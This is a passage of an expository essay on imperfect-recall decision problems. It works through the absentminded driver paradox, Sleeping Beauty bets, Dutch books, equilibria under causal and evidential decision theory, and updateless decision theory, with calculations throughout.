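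The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz reaches a conclusion close to that of Aumann and colleagues by a different analysis. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), he accepts that the driver's evaluation of his strategies changes on the road because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected this. He denies that the change gives the driver a reason to abandon his plan, and calls the danger "only apparent". This distinction seems useful, since a driver can value his prospects differently at an exit without having a better option there than following his plan. It leaves open whether he can really choose a rule for both exits at once, an objection Piccione and Rubinstein had raised against Aumann and colleagues six years earlier.

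### Reconsidering only at the first exit

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a different solution in the 1997 symposium. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, a driver who reviews his plan at an exit assumes that this is his first review, and therefore that he is at the first exit. Setting a = 1 in the formula for the best revision gives (7 − 3)/6 = 2/3, so he no longer wants to change the plan he made at the bar.

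Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to make sense of. They see one argument for it, which is that a driver who wants to change his plan may infer that he hasn't had the opportunity before, since he would have taken it. But then he should also be able to infer something from not wanting to change it. If he reviews the 2/3 plan and confirms it, he would have done the same at the first exit and driven on two times out of three, so he may now be at the second. Over the nine nights above, he would assume 15 times that he was at the first exit and be wrong six times. The rule produces the right plan, but it does so by giving him a belief that he has good reason to reject.

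Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, restate the problem that unless the driver is certain he is at the first exit, he will want to change his strategy as soon as he gets to one. Sequential equilibrium normally requires each choice to be the best one given the player's beliefs at that point. In Halpern and Pass's version, players choose their strategies before the game and commit to them. They concede that this departs from the usual idea that players reconsider as they go, and say a definition that allowed reconsidering would be of great interest. In his reply in the symposium, Battigalli takes a middle position, in which a driver who reconsiders may change his present action and his plans for situations that the original plan would never have led to.

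### Two drivers in place of one

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that the problem is badly formulated, because one can and should describe decision problems so that no path crosses the same information set twice. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests. One of them, chosen at random with equal probability, acts at the first exit, and the other acts at the second if the car gets that far. Neither knows which exit he is at, and each takes the other's behaviour as given.

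If one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q, their shared expected payoff is

2p + 2q − 3pq.

When p and q are equal, this is the driver's own formula, 4p − 3p². If one agent continues with probability 2/3, the other's choice does not affect the expected payoff, so both using 2/3 is an equilibrium. It is the only one in which they behave alike, and its expected payoff is 4/3.

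But there is another equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always leaves. Half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the car home, so the expected payoff is 2. Neither agent can improve on it alone. The driver can't use this equilibrium, because he would have to act as one agent at one exit and the other agent at the next, and he can't tell which he is. Piccione and Rubinstein use it to argue that the two-agent game isn't just a restatement of the driver's problem, since the game has a solution that his problem lacks.

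They also doubt that anybody at an exit would think of himself as one of two selves, equally likely to act first, who take each other's choices as settled. Since neither self controls the other, this description rules out from the start the possibility that produced the paradox, that a driver might decide now what to do at a later exit. Lipman, another contributor to the symposium, observes in *More Absentmindedness* that Gilboa makes essentially the same argument as Aumann and colleagues. He also objects to the idea that there is one true way to model an agent with imperfect recall, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him.

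They don't reach a firm view. They call commitment to the ex ante optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but this doesn't identify which step in the driver's reasoning at the exit is wrong. One of their suggestions is that he shouldn't maximise expected payoff there in the usual way. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice treats the possible states of the world as independent of what the agent does. "I am at the second exit" isn't such a state, because the driver can be there only if he continued at the first, and he made that choice in the same way as he is choosing now.

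### Why the journey seems worth more at an exit

A further puzzle remains even if the driver never thinks of changing his plan. The 2/3 plan is worth 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 at an exit, as Grove and Halpern (1997) pointed out in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the journey, but he would refuse it at the first exit he reaches, even though he was certain all along that he would get there.

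Over the nine nights, he gets home twice and reaches the motel four times, for a total payoff of 12, so his average per night is 12/9 = 4/3. The average per exit counts each night's payoff once for every exit he sees that night. He sees two exits on the nights he reaches home or the motel, so those payoffs count twice, while the payoff for the wrong part of town counts once. The total is then 24 over 15 exits, and 24/15 = 1.6. Both averages are correct, but the average per exit is higher because he sees more exits on the better nights.

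Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, make the point with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves at each exit with probability 1/2, and the passenger can't tell the exits apart. At the start and at each exit, someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so he would lose $5 on average by buying the ticket. At an exit, he thinks it twice as likely that he is at the first as at the second, so he puts the chance at ⅔ × ¼ + ⅓ × ½ = 1/3, and the ticket seems to gain him $3.33 on average. He should therefore refuse the ticket at the start but accept it at an exit, even though he knew from the start that he would reach one.

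This is the right policy. If he buys at every exit, he spends $30 and wins nothing half the time, spends $60 and wins nothing a quarter of the time, and spends $60 and wins $200 in the remaining quarter, for an average gain of $5. Tickets at the first exit are as bad as tickets at the start, but tickets at the second are good enough to make up for them, and he can't choose to buy at only one of the exits. Aumann and colleagues distinguish this from the driver's paradox. Buying at the start and buying at an exit are different acts, so he can consistently reject one and accept the other. The plan he would make at the start for the exits is still the right one when he reaches them. Aumann and colleagues add that the effect doesn't require absentmindedness. In their second example, a passenger who is merely forgetful values a $100 prize at $33.33 at the start and at $50 at each of two later points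 that he is sure to reach.

Lipman thinks that Gilboa's two agents give a very clear resolution of the puzzle, and the arithmetic supports this. If both agents use the 2/3 coin, a particular agent acts first with probability 1/2 and second with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so he has to act with probability 5/6. In the remaining sixth of cases, the other agent has already left at the first exit, for a payoff of 0. Learning that he has to act rules out those cases and raises the expected payoff from 4/3 to 1.6, since 5/6 × 1.6 = 4/3. The single driver gets no such news, because he is certain to see at least one exit.

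Grove and Halpern argue that the expected value of a game in the middle of play isn't well defined under absentmindedness until one adds further assumptions. They compare two ways of adding them. One counts every exit equally and gives 1.6. The other divides each night's probability among its exits, which leaves the value at 4/3 and removes the discrepancy. The drawback of the second method is that if someone told the driver he was at the first exit, he would have to expect his coin to make him leave half the time, although he knows it does so only one time in three. This happens because the method assigns a total probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit, and half of that comes from nights on which he leaves there.

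Counting every exit equally can also mislead the driver if someone offers to buy the journey from him. Suppose that at each exit he can stop and collect 1.5. The driver with the 2/3 plan values going on at 1.6, so he always refuses and averages 4/3 a night. If he always accepted, he would collect 1.5 at the first exit every night. He can sell his journey only once, unlike the passenger, who can buy a ticket at each exit and collect on both. The first offer always comes at the first exit, where the journey is worth only 4/3.

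## Sleeping Beauty's bets: which beliefs and decision rules carry out the plan

The driver's beliefs depend on his own choices, which makes them awkward to work with. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle removes this complication. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel alike, and Beauty knows the whole procedure. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

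Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the main reason for each answer to the probability of heads. Halfers give weight to each possible history and answer 1/2, because Beauty was certain to wake at least once whichever way the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders give weight to each possible occasion of waking and answer 1/3, because only a third of the wakings follow heads if the researchers repeat the experiment many times.

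A thirder can also argue that there are four combinations of coin and day, each with a probability of 1/4, and that waking rules out "heads and Tuesday". That leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of which has heads. A halfer can reply that nobody picked a day at random and put Beauty into it. If the coin lands tails, she lives through both days, so Monday and Tuesday aren't rival possibilities the way heads and tails are.

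Philosophers still disagree about which belief Beauty should hold. *Sleeping Beauty* (Ackermans 2024) gives a new argument for thirding, based on a comparison with a case in which Beauty has a lucid dream each day, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving. But to carry out a plan, an agent also needs a rule for acting on its belief, and a belief that works well with one rule can work badly with another.

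### One bet and four answers

Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a bet that wins her 1 if the coin landed tails and loses her c if it landed heads. On Sunday she can work out the best plan without deciding what she should believe on waking. If she always accepts, she wins 2 on tails, because she bets twice, and loses c on heads. Her expected gain is ½ × 2 − ½ × c, or 1 − c/2, so the best plan is to accept whenever c is below 2.

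Suppose she has forgotten this plan and must judge the bet when she wakes. If she follows CDT, she counts only the bet in front of her, because accepting it has no effect on what she does at another waking. If she follows EDT, she takes her acceptance as evidence that she accepts at every waking, so she counts two wins if the coin landed tails. She can combine either rule with either belief.

| Rule and belief | How she values accepting | Accepts when c is below | Average result at c = 1.5 | Average result at c = 3 |
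|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × c | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| EDT with halving | ½ × 2 − ½ × c | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| EDT with thirding | ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × c | 4 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| CDT with halving | ½ × 1 − ½ × c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At c = 3, a thirder who follows EDT expects to gain 1/3 by accepting, so she accepts and loses an average of 0.5 per experiment. At c = 1.5, a halfer who follows CDT expects to lose 0.25 by accepting, so she refuses and misses an average gain of 0.25 per experiment.

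The two successful pairings agree because each counts the extra waking exactly once. As Conitzer explains, thirding multiplies the probability of a history by the number of wakings in it, while EDT multiplies the payoff by that number, which has the same effect on expected value. An evidential thirder does both and so overvalues bets on tails, while a causal halfer does neither and undervalues them.

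A causal halfer still does badly if Beauty can collect only once. Suppose she bets at each waking, but on tails the researchers pick one of her two bets at random and cancel the other. The best plan is now to accept when c is below 1. A causal thirder allows for a 50% chance that a tails bet doesn't count, so she values accepting at ⅔ × ½ − ⅓ × c and also accepts below 1. An evidential halfer expects one win on tails and reaches the same limit. The causal halfer now accepts only below 1/2, and the evidential thirder accepts anything below 2. Both limits are wrong by a factor of two, as before.

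The forgetful passenger from the previous section is another test case, because his ticket also pays out more than once. He gains $5 on average by buying a $30 ticket at every exit. Aumann and colleagues calculate that the fair price at an exit is $33.33. A causal thirder gets this price by putting the chance that the car passes both exits at 1/3. An evidential halfer gets it by dividing an expected $50 in prizes by an average of 1.5 tickets. A causal halfer puts the chance at 1/4 and won't pay more than $25, so he refuses the $30 ticket and misses the average gain of $5. An evidential thirder would pay up to $40. If the price were $35, he would buy at every exit and lose an average of $2.50 per journey.

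### Why two of the pairings keep to the plan

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define both beliefs for any decision tree. Suppose an agent that follows a certain plan finds itself at an information set. Under what they call generalised thirding,

P(I am at point h) = P(the plan reaches h) ÷ N,

where h is a decision point in the set and N is the expected number of visits to the set in one run. Under generalised double halving,

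P(the run follows history z) = P(the plan produces z) ÷ R,

where z is a complete history that passes through the set and R is the probability of visiting the set at least once. Histories that miss the set get a probability of zero.

For Beauty, N is 1.5 and R is 1. The heads waking therefore gets 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3 under the first formula, while the heads history keeps its probability of 1/2 under the second. For a driver who continues with probability 2/3, N is 5/3, so the first formula gives a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first exit. R is again 1, since he always reaches an exit, so a halving driver gives each destination the same probability as he did in the bar. A double halfer is so called because she gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after someone tells her that it is Monday.

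Tewolde and colleagues ask which plans an agent would keep to. For CDT with thirding, they use the one-off-deviation equilibrium. For EDT with halving, a plan is an equilibrium if the agent can't expect to do better by changing its rule at its current information set, assuming it follows the new rule at every visit to that set and keeps the rest of the plan fixed. They credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) with showing that every ex ante optimal plan is an equilibrium under EDT with halving, and that every equilibrium under EDT with halving is also one under CDT with thirding. An agent with either pairing therefore never has a reason to abandon an ex ante optimal plan.

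An agent using EDT with halving evaluates a new rule for its present set by adding up the payoffs of the histories that pass through the set, weighted by their probabilities under the new rule, and dividing the total by R. The new rule can't change R, because nothing the agent does at the set affects whether it gets there for the first time. The new rule also can't change the payoff from histories that miss the set. So the rule that looks best at the set is also the one that would have looked best for that set beforehand. For CDT with thirding, the general proof follows the argument about slopes that explained why the driver has no reason to change his 2/3 plan at an exit.

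Without absentmindedness, the agent visits each information set at most once, so N equals R and the two belief formulas agree. The two decision rules also agree, because there is no other visit to the same set that the present act could be evidence about. The forgetful gardener therefore makes the same choice under either pairing.

These results protect a plan that is already optimal, but they don't help an agent that has settled on a worse one. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent at set A chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it comes back to A for a second choice without knowing that it has been there. At a later set B it chooses X or Y. The sequence L, R, X yields 5, the sequence R, Y yields 1, and every other sequence yields nothing. If l and r are the probabilities of L and R at A, and x is the probability of X at B, the expected payoff is

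5lrx + r(1 − x).

The best plan is to toss a fair coin to choose between L and R at A and always choose X at B, which is worth 5/4. But the plan "R, then Y" is an equilibrium under both pairings, although it is worth only 1. If the agent expects to choose Y at B, it can't do better than R at A, and if it always chooses R at A, it can't do better than Y at B. It could gain only by changing both choices at once. An agent using EDT can't do this, because it treats its choice at A as evidence only about other visits to A.

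CDT can leave the agent with an even worse plan. Suppose the agent always chooses C at A and X at B, which yields nothing. Getting the 5 requires L on one visit to A and R on the next, but a single deviation changes only one visit, so the plan is an equilibrium under CDT with thirding. An evidential halfer would abandon it, because a new rule for A can produce both actions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, therefore treat both kinds of equilibrium as relaxations of optimal play.

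Beauty doesn't have this problem with her bets. She has only one information set, and their payoffs add up, so her choice at the other waking doesn't change the value of accepting now. A causal thirder therefore finds the best policy for the bets without any help, while a causal reasoner with the red and green buttons may keep pressing green.

### The driver as an evidential reasoner

The driver can also use EDT to choose a coin when he reaches an exit. He assumes that whatever coin he uses now, he uses at both exits. If he is a halfer, he gives each destination the same probability as he did in the bar. A coin that makes him continue with probability p therefore still has an expected value of 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3.

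If he is a thirder, he weights the coin's value from each exit, 4p − 3p² and 4 − 3p, by his probabilities of being there, 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). Its overall value is therefore

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)] ÷ (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p).

The slope of this expression is zero when 8 − 12p − 6p² = 0. Dividing by −6 gives p² + 2p − 4/3 = 0, and the positive solution is p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. At an exit, this coin seems to be worth about 1.67, compared with 1.6 for the coin he chose in the bar. But a driver who uses it earns only about 1.275 a night, while the coin chosen in the bar earns him 1.333.

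He goes wrong by maximising his average payoff per exit reached, which counts the nights that end at home or the motel twice. Over 1,000 nights, changing from 2/3 to 0.53 lowers his total payoff from about 1,333 to 1,275, but it also lowers the number of exits he reaches from about 1,667 to 1,528. His average rises only because he reaches fewer exits, which does not benefit him.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, uses these calculations to argue that the paradox arises only for thirders. He thinks an agent who applies ordinary decision theory to such cases should be a halfer. The case against combining thirding with EDT is convincing. But a causal thirder can also keep to 2/3, so it doesn't follow that thirding itself is the mistake.

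Schwarz separately objects that a driver who is a causal thirder is content with the 2/3 coin only if he is already sure that he uses it. But once he is sure, every other coin looks just as good to him, and it isn't clear what could have made him sure. This objection seems right if the one-off test is meant to find a plan. It is less damaging if the driver remembers the plan from the bar and only wants to know whether to depart from it.

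Schwarz is also wrong to object that no coin would pass the test if the first exit also led to a motel worth 1. Leaving would then be worth (1 + 4p)/(1 + p) and continuing (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). These are equal at p = 1/2, so that coin passes the test, and it is also the best one to choose in the bar.

### Drivers who can't make up their minds

EDT has a clear advantage when the driver has no coin, the case in which both of his possible plans failed the one-off test. If he continues, he can infer that he continues at both exits and will end up at the motel, for a payoff of 1. If he leaves, he can infer that he has never passed an exit, so he is at the first one and will get 0. He therefore continues, as he planned in the bar, whether he is a halfer or a thirder.

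A causal reasoner with no coin to toss goes back and forth between his options. In the blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz compares this reasoner's situation with a story in which Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and is waiting for you there. The more you incline towards one city, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. Your deliberation can settle only when you are equally confident of going to each.

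The driver's resting point is different. Suppose that at an exit he has confidence x that he is someone who continues, and he assumes that he does the same at both exits. He is at the second exit with probability x/2, and leaving there would get him 4, so leaving now is worth 2x. Continuing now is worth 1 if he is someone who continues, and 4 if he is someone who leaves, because he would then leave at the next exit. Its expected value is therefore x + 4(1 − x), or 4 − 3x, which equals 2x when x = 4/5. A driver who is 80% confident that he continues has no reason to change his confidence, but he also has no reason to prefer either action. Schwarz points out that this kind of equilibrium determines what an agent should believe about his choice, but not which option he should choose.

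An agent can usually solve this problem by tossing a coin to make the choice. In the same post, however, Schwarz shows that this doesn't help a driver who follows CDT and is a halfer. For simplicity, Schwarz makes home worth 1 and everything else worth 0, so the best plan in the bar is to toss a fair coin at each exit, for an expected payoff of 1/4. When the driver is at an exit and assumes that he uses the fair coin, tossing it is still worth 1/4, but simply continuing seems to be worth 3/8. (The post gives 1/2 because it leaves one term of the formula unchanged when the coin changes, but continuing looks better with either figure.) If he then decides to continue without tossing, he expects to pass both exits, and leaving looks better. Whatever coin he has settled on, either always continuing or always leaving seems better to him than tossing it.

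The trouble comes from the way a halfer divides each night's probability among its exits, a drawback described in the previous section. It leads him to believe that if this is the first exit, a fair coin will make him continue only one time in three. Schwarz concludes in a later paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, that the four combinations of belief and decision rule all give different solutions to the driver's problem. Two of them favour the 2/3 coin, but an evidential halfer prefers it to every other coin, while a causal thirder who expects to use it finds the others just as good.

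### Bets that lose money whatever happens

Philosophers often test beliefs with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers, which Conitzer sets out as follows. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. She loses 5 either way, because on heads she spends 25 and collects 20, while on tails she buys the second bet twice, so she spends 35 and collects 30.

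A causal halfer regards each of these bets as fair and would want them if the terms were slightly better. But an evidential halfer refuses the bet she is offered on waking. She expects to gain 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails, for an average loss of 5. Conitzer credits this reply to Draper and Pust (2008), which builds on earlier work by Frank Arntzenius.

A similar pair of bets guarantees a loss for an evidential thirder. At each waking she accepts the bet from earlier in this section that wins 1 on tails and loses 3 on heads. If the bookmaker has also sold her a bet on Sunday that wins 2.5 on heads and loses 2.5 on tails, she ends up losing 0.5 however the coin lands. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers avoid this kind of guaranteed loss. According to Conitzer, the proof covers Beauty's problem and variations on it, but assumes that Beauty has the same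 information every time she wakes.

The fairness of Hitchcock's argument depends on how one counts the repeated bet. The bookmaker uses nothing that Beauty doesn't know. He could fall asleep and wake up with her, forget what she forgets, and offer the same bet every time. She also knows in advance that she will face the bet twice on tails. The argument therefore seems to be a fair test of the whole way she makes decisions.

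It is less fair as a test of her belief alone. Suppose someone who is awake on Sunday can bet on heads at even odds, but the bookmaker will double the stake if the coin lands tails. She should refuse, but that wouldn't suggest she thinks tails more likely than heads. A halfer can say the same about Beauty's bet. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* keeps the halfer's belief and rejects CDT as unsuitable for the problem. In another blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz likewise argues that a halfer's vulnerability to such bets doesn't show she is irrational.

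Joseph Halpern's Dutch book against thirders has a more serious fault, which is that it depends on hiding the number of bets from Beauty. Suppose she pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and then pays 20 on Monday for a bet that returns 30 on tails. A thirder would accept both bets and lose 5 however the coin landed. But she loses on tails only if the bookmaker stays away on Tuesday. If he offers the second bet again that day, she gains 5 on tails. If she knows he will stay away, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday, so she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and refuses to pay 20.

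Draper and Pust argue against one kind of halfer without using repeated bets. David Lewis thought that on waking, Beauty should give 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the tails wakings. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out one tails waking, and her probability for heads rises to 2/3. A bookmaker can therefore sell her a bet on Sunday for 50 that pays 100 on tails, then tell her on Monday what day it is and sell her a bet for 66 that pays 100 on heads. She spends 116 and gets back 100. She makes each bet only once, so it doesn't matter whether she follows CDT or EDT. A double halfer avoids this loss because her probability for heads stays at 1/2 on Monday, so she won't pay 66.

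### A trap for evidential reasoners

Conitzer's own Dutch book targets EDT and works whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder. In his version, she always wakes on both days and on waking learns only the colour of her room. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

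If the second coin lands "grey", she spends 44 and collects 42. If it lands "opposite", she buys the second bet twice, so she spends 68 and collects 66. She is therefore certain to lose 2 if she accepts every bet.

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out only one of the four equally likely results of the two coins, black followed by grey. Two of the remaining three include "opposite", so she gives it a probability of 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because each of the three results leads to exactly one white room. A causal reasoner values the payout at ⅔ × 33 = 22 and won't pay 24 for it. An evidential reasoner notices that white and black play the same part in the experiment, so if she accepts in a white room, she very probably accepts in a black one too. She therefore expects to gain 9 twice if the coin lands "opposite". Accepting seems to be worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ ×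 24 = 4, so she accepts.

A policy of always buying the second bet loses 3 on average when judged in advance. Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty wakes in a white room, she counts what she would win in a black room, but she has already ruled out the one history in which betting in a black room loses. She makes the opposite selection when she wakes in a black room.

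The repeated bets are fair here, since Beauty knows the rules and the bookmaker needs to know only the colour of the room. The argument depends on how strongly she treats one choice as evidence about another. If accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black room by r, the bet seems to be worth 6r − 2, so she accepts whenever r is above 1/3. An evidential reasoner could avoid this conclusion by denying that her choices are linked even this closely, but that is hard to maintain when the rooms differ only in colour.

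Conitzer's result is consistent with the theorem that EDT with halving keeps to the best plan. In that theorem, an act is evidence only about other visits to the same information set. The white room and the black room are different information sets, and Beauty never visits either of them twice, so under the theorem's version of EDT, as under CDT, she refuses the bet. The theorem doesn't cover an evidential reasoner who also takes account of similar decisions at other information sets, and such a reasoner may accept the bet.

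### The driver and the bookmaker

Schwarz suggests that a bookmaker could exploit a thirding driver by buying his coin before he sets out and selling it back to him at the first exit, where it seems worth more. This argument has the same fault as Halpern's. If the driver knows that the bookmaker sells only at the first exit, he can infer from the offer that he is there.

A fairer test has the bookmaker make the same offer at every exit. Suppose the driver passes the first exit with probability 2/3. In the bar, he can take a bet that wins him 7 if he reaches home or the motel and loses him 12 if he ends up in the wrong part of town. At each exit, he can take a bet that loses him 4 if he reaches home or the motel and wins him 10 if he ends up in the wrong part of town. If he follows CDT and is a halfer, he still gives probability 2/3 to reaching home or the motel when he is at an exit, so he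 expects to gain 2/3 from each bet and takes them all. But he loses 1 overall if he passes the first exit, because he takes the exit bet twice and loses 8 on it while winning 7 on the bar bet, and he loses 2 overall if he leaves at the first exit, because he loses 12 and wins 10.

A causal reasoner is safe from every pair of bets of this form only if their odds of reaching home or the motel are exactly twice as high at an exit as in the bar. Here the odds are 2 to 1 in the bar, so they must be 4 to 1 at an exit, which is a probability of 0.8. Thirding gives this probability because it counts each journey with two exits twice.

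This doesn't support the plan of continuing with probability 0.53, even though that plan also relies on thirding. The driver is safe from the bookmaker only because he judges each bet by itself and doesn't treat it as evidence that he takes the same bet at the other exit. To arrive at 0.53, he has to treat his choice of coin as evidence that he uses the same coin at the other exit. If he treated the bets that way too, he would count the longer journeys twice in his beliefs and twice in his winnings, and the bookmaker could trap him with the same kind of bets that trap an evidential thirder in Beauty's position. If he instead judged his coin the way he judges the bets, he would have no reason to depart from 2/3.

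## Working the plan out again at every decision

When the driver reaches an exit, he may have forgotten the plan he made in the bar as well as the exits he has passed. If he still knows the road and the payoffs, he can work out the 2/3 coin again. Regenerating a plan means computing it again at each decision instead of remembering it.

An agent with perfect recall can easily work its plan out again at every decision. Halpern and Pass observe that such an agent arguably doesn't need to know its own strategy, because at each information set it can compute a plan that is best from the outset and make the move that plan specifies. If several moves are equally good, any of them will do. For a forgetful agent, the calculation may give a different result once a decision is under way, and when several plans are equally good, it may matter a great deal which one the agent picks.

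### A program that offers to be replaced

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a computer program that calculates the rational coin at each exit and lets the driver accept it (Y) or replace it from then on (N). The program models a driver who works out his plan again at every exit.

If the program recommends 2/3 and N would install a coin that continues with probability 1/3, a driver who is sure he would have typed Y at any earlier exit expects to gain 0.2 by typing N. Five typical exits on the 2/3 plan include three first exits and two second exits. Typing N at a first exit lowers the expected payoff of that journey from 4/3 to 1, so he loses 1 in total over the three first exits. Typing N at a second exit raises the expected payoff from 2 to 3, so he gains 2 over the two second exits, for a net gain of 1 over all five.

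This accounting is correct for a driver who types Y with rare exceptions, but wrong for one who types N whenever he sees the question, since he sees it only at the first exit and loses 1/3 every night. An agent that relies on regeneration is like the second driver, because whatever reasoning leads it to type N now would also have led it to type N at the first exit.

Most drivers would fall in between. If the driver types Y with probability y, he faces the question at a second exit on a fraction 2y/3 of nights. Typing N there gains him 1, or 2y/3 per night on average. At the first exit, Y is worth 2 − 2y/3 and N is worth 1, so typing N lowers his payoff by 1 − 2y/3. N therefore looks better when y is above 3/4, and Y when it is below. His average payoff per night is 1 + y − 2y²/3.

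| How often he types Y | Average payoff per night |
|---|---|
| Always | 1.33 |
| Three times in four | 1.375 |
| Half the time | 1.33 |
| Never | 1 |

Piccione and Rubinstein say that, intuitively, a rational driver should type Y whatever coin N would install. That is right if he has to give the same reply every time. But if he can choose his reply at random, he does best to type N a quarter of the time, which earns him more than 4/3, the most any coin could earn him in the original problem. He gains because a reply of N stays in the machine until the second exit and makes him a little more likely to leave there than at the first. The original problem doesn't allow such a trace of the past, so typing N is tempting partly because it gives him a memory aid.

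A program that recommended 4/9 would pass this test, but Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to devise another test it would fail. Replacing the coin for the present exit only would be one such test. They take this as further evidence that the standard model leaves too much open.

### Whether the agent knows that it has changed its plan

It leaves open whether an agent knows which strategy it is using. This matters, for example, when an agent sees the result of a chance event and then forgets it. In the tree for this case, chance picks left or right with equal probability, and M is the information set where the agent has forgotten the result.

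```
left  → stop  → 2
        go on → (M) L → 3
                    R → −6
right → stop  → 2
        go on → (M) L → −2
                    R → 4
```

The best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and choose R at M, for an average of 3. An agent that has just seen left would rather go on and choose L, which yields 3 instead of 2. If it could do that after left and follow the original plan after right, it would average 3.5. But then it would choose L at one point of M and R at the other, although it supposedly can't tell the two points apart.

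If the agent always knows which strategy it is using and may change strategies, the information sets no longer describe what it knows. For example, an agent at M that remembers switching can infer that chance picked left. Halpern and Pass credit this point to Halpern's paper for the 1997 symposium, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*.

If the agent forgets the switch and regenerates its plan at M, it computes the original best plan, chooses R, and gets −6. An agent that foresees this has good reason to stop after left. In this tree, relying on regeneration helps the agent keep to its plan, because it has no reason to switch to a plan that it will forget.

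Halpern's remedy was a richer model. Piccione and Rubinstein report that it borrows from computer science work by Fagin and colleagues, and that its main contribution is a language for stating what the decision maker knows about the strategy in use. In Fagin and colleagues' approach, an agent's local state at each moment contains all the information available to it, and the agent knows a fact if that fact holds in every situation where its local state would be the same. A modeller can include the current strategy in the local state or leave it out. If the strategy is included, the agent at M can tell left from right after a switch; otherwise it has to remember or recompute the strategy some other way.

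Halpern and Pass develop the idea by adding reconsideration to the tree. At each decision, the agent has a small probability ε of getting a chance to revise its strategy. It gets at most one chance and remembers having had it. Exits where the driver can reconsider, and exits after that, therefore form a separate information set from ordinary exits. As ε shrinks towards zero, the best plan for this larger game approaches continuing with probability 2/3 at ordinary exits and 1/3 after a chance to reconsider. These are the two coins that seemed to conflict, but Halpern and Pass see no inconsistency in using both because they apply in different situations. The result agrees with the accounting for the five exits, where a rare N was a good reply.

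They also show how to represent a driver who changes only his present action and forgets that he has done so. The later exits then return to the same information set as the others, which gives the one-off test. Much of the dispute between Piccione and Rubinstein and their critics therefore depends on what a driver who changes his mind remembers about it, which the original story doesn't specify.

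Piccione and Rubinstein agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that the right way to proceed will stay mysterious "until we have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". Such a model would have to specify what the agent stores, when it computes, and whether one computation can overwrite the next, none of which a decision tree specifies.

### Choosing the output of a computation

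Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Under UDT, an agent does at every decision what the plan best from its original standpoint says. It doesn't have to remember that plan, since it can compute it again each time. The driver's problem then looks like a short program:

```
journey(S, i, j):
    if S(i) is "leave", the payoff is 0
    if S(j) is "leave", the payoff is 4
    otherwise the payoff is 1
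```

Here S is the driver's decision procedure, and i and j are random numbers, drawn separately at the two exits. The same S appears in both lines, so the driver can't change one without changing the other. He looks for the S with the highest average payoff over all values of i and j, and finds that it should return "leave" for a third of the possible random numbers. He then applies S to the number drawn at the exit he has reached.

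No information passes between the exits, but the driver gets the same result at the second as at the first, just as two unconnected calculators display the same answer to the same sum. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that most problems in which an agent's choice is tied to something it doesn't cause involve someone who predicts the agent. Here the tie comes only from the driver's poor memory. Yudkowsky also finds it strange to suppose that the reasonable choice at an exit could differ from the best policy, or that finding it should need a different kind of reasoning.

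The driver's calculation for choosing his coin never uses the probability that he is at the first exit. This is an advantage, since the trouble at the exits began when he multiplied by that probability, but it can also seem unsatisfying, because it matters to him which exit he is at. A UDT driver can still have a belief about which exit he is at and use it to answer questions or judge what a bet is worth.

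UDT also avoids two failures of evidential decision theory. An evidential reasoner could get stuck with "R, then Y" for a payoff of 1, because getting 5/4 required changing its choices at two information sets together. UDT finds the better plan because it compares whole plans. In Conitzer's experiment with coloured rooms, UDT refuses the second bet in every room, because a policy of accepting loses 3 on average from Sunday's standpoint.

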